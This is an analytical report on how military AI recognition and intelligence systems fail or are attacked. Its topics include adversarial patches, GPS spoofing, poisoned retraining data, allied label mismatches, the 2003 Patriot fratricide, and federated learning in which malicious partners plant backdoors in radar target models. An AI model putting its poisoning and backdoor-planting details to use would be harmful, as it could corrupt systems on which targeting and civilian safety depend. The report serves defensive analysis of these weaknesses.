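The best evidence that such attacks fail comes from road signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced patterns from three earlier studies and tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four commercial car models. They drove towards each sign at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, on sunny afternoons, three times per combination of car, sign and pattern. Of 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two, which both involved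 stop signs and the same car model, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar recognition models.

Memory may be part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, and still had it there a minute after the researchers hid it. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern must work at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose a pattern hides an object in 90% of frames and the system checks 20 independent frames. The object's chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A false object that fools the system in only 10% of frames has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of being recorded at least once. Real frames are not independent, since neighbouring ones resemble each other, but a military system that stores detections would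 similarly be harder to hide from and easier to fill with decoys.

However, this memory can't fully explain the failures, because all six combinations failed against the car without it and the only car that was fooled had it. The patterns probably also failed because their designers had optimised them on other models.

Printing and viewing conditions further reduce the effectiveness of adversarial patterns. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patterns and their printed versions. That figure overstates the problem, because a pixel's difference can be too small to matter, but it shows that the model never receives exactly the pattern designed on the computer. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), printed patterns partly succeeded against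 person detectors but failed under most shifts and rotations in the difficult cases. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that patterns that are easier to apply to vehicles are less effective.

By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports high success rates for patterns worn by volunteers, across distances and angles, with 20 trials of each combination. The results may differ because the test conditions differed. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that the effect of a pattern already in place depends on the camera's path, the distance, the target's pose and the surroundings. Success or failure in one courtyard is therefore weak evidence of how well a pattern would work against a drone circling a wood.

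Software that searches images for patterns printed to fool object detectors can help, but it may also cause errors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 frames containing such patterns. Two tools removed the patterns effectively, while a third, PAD, tended to mistake people for patterns. In a targeting system, that fault could remove civilians from the image.

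### False positions and missing signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Jamming drowns those signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates them with false timing, so the receiver may report a wrong position without warning. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a one-microsecond error in one signal changes the calculated distance to that satellite by about 300 metres, roughly the distance between the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the intended target.

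The classifier may still label the drone's image correctly, but the label now has false coordinates. Fusion software may then match it to the wrong database entry or to a second, nonexistent launcher. Kunertova describes how some drones can also find their position by comparing the view from a downward camera with stored satellite images and combining this with data from motion sensors.

Software can compare the two positions and raise an alarm if they differ by more than their normal errors would explain. If the typical errors are *a* and *b* and are independent, the typical difference is √(*a*² + *b*²). With errors of 5 metres for satellite navigation and 40 metres for the camera method, that is about 40 metres. An alarm set at three times this value, about 120 metres, would catch a jump of 300 metres but probably miss a false shift of 80 metres.

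Ships broadcast their identity, position and type over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A receiving station cannot verify these messages from AIS alone. A crew can enter a false type or switch the transmitter off, and even with an honest crew, a ship will broadcast a false position if its navigation receiver has been spoofed. A classifier that relies on these messages may label a naval vessel "fishing boat". Checking AIS against radar can reveal ships that have no matching message and messages that report a ship where there is none.

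Disruption in the Baltic shows how hard it can be to trace the source of interference. Between 21 and 23 November 2026, satellite navigation was disrupted near Stockholm, Gotland, the Åland Islands, Helsinki and Tallinn, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). The Swedish transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm, but said it would need concrete evidence to blame a foreign state. A Danish naval officer mainly suspected Russia. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) reports that an analyst attributed the jamming over Stockholm to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. The two explanations are compatible, since the ship could have been Russian.

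Interference also forced a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio to climb again, according to Katola. The plane landed on time after changing its runway and approach direction. Walsroder Zeitung's *GPS-Störungen auf der Ostsee nehmen zu* reports that captains at sea increasingly have to use alternatives to GPS to stay on course. In these cases, people knew the signal was unreliable and had another way to navigate.

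A gap in the data is more dangerous when software treats it as an empty area. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a launcher is on a certain road, and that a drone would find it 95% of the time. If the drone searches the whole road and reports nothing, the chance falls to 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1.2%. If jamming cuts off the video for half the road, the drone would find the launcher only 47.5% of the time. If it then reports nothing, the chance is 0.105 / 0.905, or about 12%. A map that doesn't distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "not searched" would understate the chance that a launcher is there about tenfold.

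### Tampering between sensor and model

An intruder on the network could replace a drone's live video with an old recording of an empty road. If a launcher were now on that road, the camera would film it, but the model would receive the old recording and correctly find no vehicle. Video of the same road sent from a second drone over a separate link would expose the substitution. A digital signature added inside the camera could reveal that the images were altered in transit, but a genuine image of a decoy would also carry a valid signature.

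Public footage can also give a system false data. Russian sources began posting large numbers of AI-altered flag-raising videos in June 2026 to claim parts of Ukraine that Russian forces had not seized, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is Integrating AI Models into its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*. A system that gathers such videos could record a village as captured when it was not. Some units may have altered footage to persuade their own leadership that they had met deadlines. In those cases, a signature identifying the unit would not help its commanders much, because the unit would be the source of the false data. Recent satellite images of the village would be a better check.

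### How false field data enters the next training set

A false image may affect more than one decision if the system stores it and developers later train the model on it. The risk is greatest when software labels the stored images with the model's own answers, which saves the cost of human annotators.

Suppose a system saves every image that its model scores at 0.8 or higher and uses these images to retrain the model. An enemy puts out inflatable launchers, which the model scores at 0.83, and the system saves 100 images of them, all labelled "launcher". Because the labels all agree, the retrained model may score the decoys close to 1, although nobody has learned anything new about them. The decoys would then appear on the screen of an operator who had set the threshold at 0.9 to keep out doubtful cases.

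Missed vehicles can also corrupt later training data. If netting hides a howitzer and the software stores the scene as background, the next model trained on that data learns to treat netting as background. Test images from the same stored data would contain the same errors, so they wouldn't reveal the change. Outdated records can also introduce errors without enemy action. If software had taken its labels from the target database, images of the Minab school would have entered the training data labelled as a military facility.

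The MITRE D3FEND entry *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, part of a public catalogue of cyber techniques and defences, describes a possible attack on space systems. In the final step, operators send a spacecraft a model trained on corrupted data as a routine update. The entry gives no documented case.

Kunertova recommends checking the data that enters decision-support systems and keeping training periods separate from operational use, so that engineers can isolate poisoned data. In practice, engineers could hold new images in a separate store until a second sensor or a later inspection confirmed what they showed. This would slow the model's adaptation to new vehicles and weather, a real drawback in a war. But the inspection would also produce training examples, such as images of the inflatable T-72s correctly labelled "decoy", which could train the next model to associate rounded corners with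 decoys.

### Interference or ordinary failure

Kunertova's study for the Atlantic Council concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the scale of the consequences changes once commanders depend on the systems. It also concludes that complex AI systems make it hard to tell foreign interference from system failure. The study drew on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, so it reports expert judgement rather than test results.

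The first conclusion holds for most of the methods described here. Armies used dummy tanks, false signals and jamming long before they had classifiers. Printed patterns are the best counterexample. The umbrella would not make a human pilot think the person had moved away. The weakness lies in what the model has learned, so engineers can't remove it by correcting a line of code. Alhajjar (2022) argued in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a human working with the system could recognise such an attack and correct it. Whether this counts as a new kind of vulnerability is partly a matter of definition. Decoys and jamming are the more pressing concern because many printed patterns work poorly outdoors.

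The FlyTrap tests support the second conclusion. Xie and colleagues adapted VOGUES, a defence that compares a tracker's output with a person's detected position and pose. Its alarm rate was 3.7% in normal tracking, 66.3% when the person held an ordinary umbrella and 88.8% with the original attack patterns. If one umbrella in 100 carried such a pattern, an alarm would raise the probability of an attack only from 1% to 1.3%. With patterns designed to evade the defence, the alarm rate was 52.4%, lower than for an ordinary umbrella, so an alarm would slightly reduce the probability of an attack.

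A second sensor can reveal an error without showing its cause. If radar detects a vehicle that the camera model missed, the cause could be a pattern designed to fool the model, snow or a gap in the training data. Operators can reasonably stop a strike without knowing which, but engineers need the original images and signals to find out. Two allied reports based on the same drone video are not independent evidence.

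Kunertova wants NATO to hide the inner workings of its sensitive AI systems from adversaries while still being able to tell interference from technical failure. These aims may conflict in a coalition. An ally that receives only a label and a score from another country's secret model can see that the label conflicts with its own radar data, but can't investigate why.

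## National differences in labels, rules and confidence scores

Two allies can send contradictory reports even when no adversary has interfered and every sensor works. Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who is NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, gave a hypothetical example at a satellite intelligence conference in Colorado in May 2026. Two NATO members each train a model on their own images, with their own labelling conventions and analytical priorities, then send conflicting reports to the same NATO commander. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, on what basis and with what confidence, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*.

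Suppose a truck-mounted launcher is parked in a village, and one ally reports "launcher, hostile" while the other reports "truck, unknown". Retraining one of the models may not help, because both may be working as their developers intended. The commander first needs to know whether the allies disagree about the vehicle itself or only use different words, rules and thresholds.

### Labels that divide objects differently

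A truck-mounted launcher is both a launcher and a truck. A country whose analysts follow missile units will probably label it "launcher", while one that studies supply routes may use "truck" for anything with a cab and a load. Both labels are correct under their own schemes, but fusion software that treats the categories as mutually exclusive may report a conflict or show two vehicles on the map where there is only one.

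Different labeling conventions also affect any model trained on both countries' images. If one country labels its launchers "launcher" and the other labels similar ones "truck", the effect is the same as if an attacker had flipped the labels, and the model may score real launchers too low for them to appear on the operator's screen.

A report also has to show whose side an object is on. NATO's standards for map symbols provide seven identities. An object is "pending" until someone assesses it, and "unknown" if the assessment fails to identify it. The other five are "friend", "assumed friend", "neutral", "suspect" and "hostile".

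A national system may use fewer labels. The table shows two invented schemes, each with four labels to cover the six identities that can follow an assessment.

| NATO identity | Ally A's label | Ally B's label | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friendly | Friendly | Not suspected |
| Assumed friend | Friendly | Unconfirmed | Not suspected |
| Neutral | Other | Neutral | Not suspected |
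| Unknown | Other | Unconfirmed | Not suspected |
| Suspect | Suspect | Enemy | Suspect or hostile |
| Hostile | Hostile | Enemy | Suspect or hostile |

The merged labels keep only the distinctions that both countries make. Ally A's "friendly" includes assumed friends, which Ally B calls "unconfirmed". Ally B's "unconfirmed" also includes unknown objects, which Ally A groups with neutral ones as "other". Because of these overlaps, friends, assumed friends, unknown objects and neutral objects all share one merged label. Each country started with four labels, but only two remain after merging.

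A map with two labels is of little use, so developers may prefer to translate each national label into the nearest NATO identity, but this creates new errors. Ally B's "enemy" covers both hostile and suspect vehicles, so software that translates it as "hostile" upgrades every suspect. Of 50 vehicles that Ally B labels "enemy", perhaps 10 are hostile and 40 are suspect, but the commander would see 50 hostile vehicles. The translation would add these 40 errors even if the models had classified all 50 vehicles correctly.

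Keeping both original labels avoids much of the loss. If the allies assess a vehicle the same way, each pair of labels in the table matches exactly one identity. For example, "friendly" from Ally A and "unconfirmed" from Ally B can only mean an assumed friend. Keeping both labels doesn't help with vehicles that only one ally has seen, and it can mislead if the allies judged the vehicle differently.

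### National criteria for "hostile"

Allies that use the same seven identities may still apply them differently. If a pickup with a machine gun drives towards a checkpoint at night, one country's criteria may allow its analysts to label it "hostile" because of its weapon and direction. Another country may require the crew to aim or fire first, so its analysts would label the same pickup "suspect".

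The same label can also have different consequences in different forces. In NATO usage, "hostile" describes a threat and does not by itself authorise an attack. A force whose procedures link the word more closely to permission to fire could read more into an ally's report than the ally intended.

A model trained on one country's archive tends to reproduce that country's labelling criteria. An ally that receives the model's answer sees the word "hostile" and a confidence score, but not the rule behind them.

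Shared equipment makes the problem worse. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that labels a coalition-operated Soviet-era T-72 tank hostile with 89% confidence, because the tank resembles enemy vehicles in the training data. Several NATO members have used T-72s, and their archives would label the same tank friendly. A model that labels any T-72 hostile identifies the type of tank correctly but relies on its developers' assumption about who owns it.

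### Collection priorities

A country's intelligence priorities affect its model's scores because they determine the mix of training images. Suppose Ally A collected most of its truck images near a front line, where half the trucks were military, and Ally B collected its images in quieter areas, where 5% were military. As in the earlier example of trucks on a road, Ally A's model could then give a truck an 80% probability of being military and Ally B's model only 17%, although both models found the same evidence in the image.

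If 20% of the trucks in the area of operations are military, both scores are wrong, and correcting for that proportion gives 50%. The two scores average 49%, which is close only by coincidence. If 5% of the trucks were military, the correct score would be 17%, but the average would still be 49%.

To make this correction, the commander's staff need to know the proportions in each country's training data. Lynch wants allies to agree on how to document models and their assumptions, and that documentation should include these proportions.

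### Unequal thresholds

Two allies' models can give a launcher the same confidence score and still produce different reports, because the score may be above one ally's threshold and below the other's.

The threshold also affects how much a commander can infer when an ally reports nothing. For example, a district might have 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are hostile. Ally A's system flags 80% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 20% of the others. That is 160 of each, so a vehicle flagged by Ally A has a 50% chance of being hostile. Ally B has examined one of these flagged vehicles with its own sensor and has not flagged it.

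- If Ally B's system has the same error rates as Ally A's, it would leave 32 of the 160 hostile vehicles and 128 of the 160 others unflagged. The chance that this vehicle is hostile falls to 32 / 160, or 20%.
- If Ally B has set a high threshold, so that its system flags only 30% of hostile vehicles and 1% of others, it would leave 112 hostile vehicles and about 158 others unflagged. The chance falls only to about 41%.

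Both calculations assume that the two systems err independently. A commander who doesn't know Ally B's threshold can't tell which figure is more accurate, and could wrongly treat the lack of a report from a system with a high threshold as strong evidence that Ally A is wrong.

Lynch also asked which confidence thresholds are usable in which circumstances. A single threshold for the whole alliance would not answer this, because predictions scored 0.8 by one model may be correct more often than those scored 0.8 by another. Allies can find out only by testing both models on the same data.

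### Release rules

The country that produces a report decides which details to release before sharing it with an ally. Removing details can protect a satellite, an informant or a model, but it leaves the recipient with fewer ways to explain a disagreement.

| Detail removed | A reason to remove it | What the recipient can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | It reveals how much detail the sensor can capture | Whether the label fits the object |
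| Exact date and time | They help an enemy work out a satellite's schedule | Whether the scene may have changed |
| Score and threshold | They could help an enemy look for weaknesses in the model | How doubtful the answer was |
| Name of the source | It reveals who is watching, or who is helping | Whether two reports rest on the same image |

In Minab, the age of the evidence was as important as the label. An ally that had received only "IRGC facility" and a position could not have known how old the underlying imagery was.

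Lynch pointed out that NATO has to combine material from 32 national classification systems. Lynch also said that commercial data mostly enters NATO through "exceptions and workarounds", even though a government can often buy images from commercial satellite companies openly.

Release restrictions also affect troops in the field. ABC News' *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes exercises in Estonia in May. British and French soldiers carried phones with maps of their own country's positions, but neither could see the other's positions or the data from an Estonian radar scanning for hostile drones. In another exercise, US soldiers photographed their maps and sent the pictures to a group chat. This gets positions to an ally quickly, but the photographs contain none of the data behind the map symbols, so the recipient's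 software can't easily update the symbols or match them with other reports.

### How one image becomes two confirmations

Missing source details are most dangerous when allied reports agree. Suppose that two allies both report a vehicle as hostile in the district where 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are hostile. Each system flags 80% of hostile vehicles and 20% of others, so each report favours "hostile" by four to one. If the two reports are independent, the calculation is:

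odds after both reports = odds before × 4 × 4

The odds are 1 to 4 before the reports and 16 to 4 after them, which is a probability of 80%. But if both allies analysed the same image and their models always respond to it in the same way, the second report adds nothing. The odds are then 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. Counting the vehicles gives the same results.

| Vehicles that remain | Hostile | Not hostile | Share hostile |
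|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles in the district | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Flagged by one ally | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Flagged by both, from independent images | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Flagged by both, from one image | 160 | 160 | 50% |

The second independent look removes 128 of the 160 false alarms, but a second analysis of the same image removes none, because whatever caused the first model's error also causes the second's. A commander who required 75% certainty would act in the first case and wait in the second, although the reports could be identical in both. With three allies, the calculated probability would rise to 94% if each used an independent image and stay at 50% if all three used the same one.

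Two different models sometimes disagree about one image, so a second analysis may add a little information. It will usually add much less than a second image would, especially if the first image shows a good decoy.

If a commander can't tell whether the reports share an image and the chances are even, they should put the probability that a vehicle flagged by both systems is hostile at 60%, rather than at 65%, the midpoint between 50% for a shared image and 80% for separate ones. On average, both systems would flag 72% of hostile vehicles (the average of 80% and 64%) and 12% of the others (the average of 20% and 4%). Out of 200 hostile vehicles and 800 others, they would both flag 144 hostile vehicles and 96 others, so 60% of the flagged vehicles would be hostile. The result is closer to 50% than to 80% because both systems raise the same false alarm much more often when the allies use one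 image.

Allies can count the same evidence twice even when everyone is careful. Two allies may buy the same commercial satellite image, or a third may have given it to both. A report can also return to the country that made it. Ally A tells Ally B that a vehicle is hostile, Ally B includes this in its own assessment, and Ally A later reads that assessment as confirmation. If both countries removed the source at each step to comply with release rules, neither country's analysts can tell that there was only one observation.

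A shared reference number for each original image would show when reports relied on the same image, without revealing the image itself, if allies agreed on how to record the number. It would not show every link between reports. Two separate photographs of the same inflatable launcher would have different numbers, as would two different images analysed by models trained on the same mislabelled examples.

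### The British Tornado shot down in 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the third night of the Iraq war's ground campaign, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing two British airmen. The battery's system had misclassified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the UK inquiry's findings.

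The Patriot's software classified each object by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with criteria that people had written. It was not a model trained on examples, so the case is not evidence about the error rates of modern classifiers. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base. The board of inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, draws the lesson that automatic systems work within the parameters they are given.

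The lack of an identification signal also counted against the Tornado. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded question to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and the Tornado also had the encrypted Mode 4. The battery had working Mode 4 equipment but no Mode 1 codes loaded, and the Tornado didn't reply. Ground crew had found the aircraft's Mode 4 working before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any IFF question during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

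The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. It also listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, because their absence made an accident more likely. But if the power failure had disabled both modes, loading the codes would not have saved this aircraft.

When most objects in the sky are friendly, one that fails to reply to IFF may still be more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. Suppose, using invented figures, that one missile and 999 friendly aircraft fit the broad missile profile, and that 2% of the aircraft have faulty IFF. About 20 aircraft and the missile would fail to reply, so the chance that a silent object is the missile would be about 5%. A crew that expects a missile to hit it may have good reason to fire even at a fairly low probability. Tighter criteria mattered because a profile that excluded nine in ten of the aircraft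 would have left only about two silent aircraft for each missile.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. According to the inquiry, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on general threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove gives three minutes, but measures from the classification to the aircraft's destruction.

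The crew also never received other information that might have corrected the label. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for its return, but the board said it might have taken a different route if those procedures had accounted for the Patriot positions. A US-led centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's batteries.

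The US and British governments emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF and concluded that the crew that fired had followed existing procedures. In a statement to Parliament, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) cited the IFF failure as well as wide classification criteria and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The British account is the better explanation, because an IFF fault explains why the aircraft sent no IFF reply, but not why the software treated a descending aircraft without one as a missile or why the rules then allowed the crew to fire.

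The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF signal with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of failure. Both measures would reveal the fault while the crew could still use the procedures for flying without IFF. Engineers could also read and tighten the Patriot's criteria, but a neural network has no such list of criteria to edit.

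*Algorithmic Fratricide* argues that such a failure would now spread further because every site running the same model would have the same fault, whereas the 2003 failure lay in one battery's identification system. This overstates the contrast. The missing codes and communications equipment were local problems, but the inquiry described the missile criteria as generic, so other Patriot batteries may well have used the same criteria.

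### Whether sharing rules are the main obstacle

Lynch believes that NATO's progress with AI-supported intelligence depends mainly on governance and less on additional capability. Colonel Teddy Kleisner, who works on technology integration for the US Army in Europe and Africa, takes a similar view of the Data Backbone, which the US Army built to let allies exchange sensor and position data. Engineers have tested it in Romania and the United Kingdom. Kleisner told the Associated Press that the technology works and that the harder challenges ahead are "bureaucratic".

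Admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, reportedly made a related complaint in November 2026. According to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026), which cites the outlet Rapporteur, he said outdated security policies limit the classified information that allies can share. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making NATO look hampered, so its report is weak evidence of Vandier's wording or emphasis. Even in this version, he does not rank the rules above every other problem. The day before Sputnik's report, Vandier had presented the 32 allies with a plan for a shared combat cloud due to operate in 2027, according to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026). An earlier Euronews article (2025), which quotes Vandier on the need to adapt quickly in war, also includes the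 argument that members need confidence in their data and rules that they all understand.

*NATO's digital arsenal*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), puts more weight on technology. It calls fragmented command systems that cannot easily share data a major problem for European armed forces, and warns that common standards built on American software would make Europe dependent on the United States.

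The exercises described by the Associated Press provide some evidence for both views. Major Ben Schiff, who worked on the Data Backbone, recalled that Italian and US forces had the same phones and software but still could not exchange data. New software alone would not have solved that problem. The British, French and Estonian forces used separate national systems, so they may have needed both permission and a technical connection.

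Ukraine changed its rules as well as its technology. Its DELTA system combines radar, other sensors and reports on one digital map, and Schiff said Ukraine had declassified information on Russian positions so that more people could use it. Ukraine also records the sensor data. When unusually many Russian missiles began to get through, engineers took less than an hour to find that the missiles were diving from a different altitude. They could not have found this from a list of labels alone. But Ukraine has one government, while each NATO member will keep control over what it puts into the Data Backbone.

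Looser release rules would not make national labels and thresholds match. They could increase double counting, since more allies would receive and analyse the same images. Lynch cites air defence as an example of NATO's long experience with common standards, but the loss of the Tornado showed that common procedures also need working equipment and current codes.

Military Times reported that Lynch's speech called for the allies to have one common AI model, but Breaking Defense quotes Lynch as asking for "common AI model documentation". Documentation would help a commander understand why two national models disagree. A single model would remove many of these disagreements, but two allies using it could also make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

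## Training and combining models across nations

Allies who send contradictory reports could train one model together or combine the answers of separate models. To train one model, they can pool their images or use federated learning, in which each ally trains the shared model on its own images and sends back only the changes. If they keep separate national models, the models can vote on each object.

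| Arrangement | What an ally reveals | What it gains from the others' data | How far one corrupted contributor reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Its images and labels | Examples of everything the others have photographed | Every user of the model |
| Federated learning | Model updates, which can hint at what its images show | The same in principle, minus whatever the averaging discards | Every user of the model, unless the averaging limits the damage |
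| Voting | Its model's answers | Nothing for its own model, only other opinions | One vote, if the models are independent |

### Pooled data

Pooling images does the most to close gaps in the training data. Suppose nine allies pool 10,000 images. Of these, 200 show launchers in snow, and one northern ally supplied 180 of the 200. Without that ally, the model would have only 20 such images to train on.

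An ally that fills a gap in the pool alone also controls what the model learns about it. In the same example, the other eight allies depend on the northern ally for images of launchers in snow. If an adversary gets into its archive and changes 101 of the 180 labels to "truck", wrong labels outnumber correct ones for launchers in snow, although they make up only about 1% of the pool. The other allies have too few snow images to correct the error. Their data would do even less to counter a backdoor, because none of their images would contain the trigger.

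One security advantage of pooling is that inspectors can see every image. They can run screening tools on the whole collection, compare how two allies label similar vehicles, and delete one ally's images if those turn out to be corrupt. After deleting images, they would have to retrain the model, and every ally would have to replace its copy.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

In Ukraine's version of pooling, the images stay in one place and partners bring their models to them. Its Ministry of Defence operates Avengers Labs, a platform with about 5 million labelled battlefield frames, mostly from the DELTA system. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026), thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors supply the data, which covers tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones.

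Ukraine opened its data in stages. In January 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) described the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies could train and validate their algorithms. In March, the defence minister announced access for allies who wanted to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). Ukraine reached agreements with Germany in April and Britain in August (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). Denmark joined in November.

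British officials call their access a world first, which seems to conflict with the German agreement. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, explains that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before but had never let a foreign country use the platform itself. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting. Britain has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it.

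Partners can train, fine-tune and evaluate models inside the platform but have no direct access to the dataset, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). This protects the images better than handing out copies would, though not completely. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker warn in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that attackers can extract training data from commercial foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) just by studying their outputs. A vehicle classifier probably reveals less, because it returns only a category and a score.

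The restriction also makes it harder for partners to look for poisoned data. A partner that can't open suspicious frames has to rely on Ukraine's checks or persuade Ukraine to let it run screening software inside the platform. There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned the dataset. But Russia knows that the data comes from Ukrainian cameras and could stage scenes for them, and a fault in the frames could then reach British, Danish and Ukrainian models.

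The frames fill a gap in the British and Danish archives, which have no recent footage of a large war. It is uncertain how well the resulting models would work elsewhere, since footage from Ukrainian front lines is unlikely to show how a launcher looks in an Arctic valley. According to a Ukrainian ministry cited by Antoniuk, systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Without a false-alarm rate, a partner can't tell from these figures how many alarms would be correct.

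A defence source told Janes in August that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification. One British pilot project uses Ukrainian data to help turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that protects military bases from what the UK government calls "protestors and hostile actors". People near a British base behave differently from soldiers at the front, so this project needs testing on local data before guards rely on its labels. B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) reports that Denmark and Ukraine also plan to develop models that both armed forces can use, but that the Danish defence ministry has not announced what the models will do or when they will be ready.

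### How federated learning works

In federated learning, allies train a shared model without sharing their images. A central server sends every ally the same model. Each ally trains it on its own images for a short time and returns the changed weights. The server averages these weights and sends out the result to start the next round.

The usual method of combining the weights is federated averaging, which gives more influence to allies with more images. For each weight in the model, with *k* allies taking part, the server calculates:

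new weight = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*w*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

Here *n*₁ is the number of images the first ally trained on and *w*₁ is the weight's value after that training, and so on for the other allies. If one ally has 30,000 images and returns 0.4, and another has 10,000 and returns 0.8, the new weight is (12,000 + 8,000) / 40,000, or 0.5.

The server has no access to the images, so it must use each ally's count without checking it. If the second ally falsely reported 90,000 images, the new weight would be 0.7. An ally can also return any weights it likes, whether or not they came from honest training.

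### An attack or an unusual ally

Suppose five allies have equal numbers of images, and their updates, the changes their training makes to one weight, are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 11. The fifth ally raises the mean update from 1.0 to 3.0. Plain averaging doesn't limit how far one ally can move the mean, so the fifth could raise it to 10 by sending 46.

The median, the middle value when the updates are in order, is 1.0 however large the fifth update becomes. Even if two of the five allies sent 11 and the honest ones sent 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median would be only 1.1. If three allies sent 11, the median would be 11. Statisticians call methods that resist outliers robust. Engineers can apply the median to each weight in a model separately.

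Now suppose the fifth ally is honest and is the only one that trained on launchers in snow. Its images may look so different that the model really needs a large change to recognise them. The five numbers and their median are the same as before, so the server discards its only information about snow. Plain averaging would at least have given the fifth ally a fifth of the influence.

One compromise is to cap each update. A cap of 2.0 reduces the fifth ally's update from 11 to 2.0 and brings the mean to 1.2. This keeps some of what an honest ally has learned, but a dishonest one can push the model in the same direction again in the next round.

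A full update has millions of numbers, so it contains more clues than this example, but it still may not show why an ally's model changed. Other evidence would help more. The northern ally could let the others inspect a sample of its images, or the others could test its model on any snow images they have. If doubts remain, the allies could keep the northern model separate and use it only in snow. That would keep the benefit of its training without spreading a possible fault to the shared model's other uses.

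### Federated learning on radar images

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, tested how much damage malicious partners can do. They divided radar images of ten vehicle types from the MSTAR collection among ten simulated partners, giving each a different mix of types. In each of 200 rounds, a server chose five partners at random and combined their models. The malicious partners planted a backdoor triggered by a small, well-hidden pattern.

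The table shows how often the finished model assigned images with the pattern to the type the attacker chose. Krum is a robust method that selects the update closest to its neighbours instead of averaging them all. Lockdown is an earlier defence against backdoors in federated learning.

| How the server combines updates | 1 of 10 clients malicious | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.2% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
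| Krum | 40.5% | 52.3% | 69.4% |
| Median | 35.2% | 46.8% | 65.7% |
| Lockdown | 9.4% | 16.1% | 24.8% |
| Hou and colleagues' defence | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.2% |

With plain averaging, one malicious client in ten could plant a backdoor that usually worked. Accuracy on images without the trigger pattern was 92.8%, against about 95% without an attack, so a routine accuracy test might not have revealed the backdoor.

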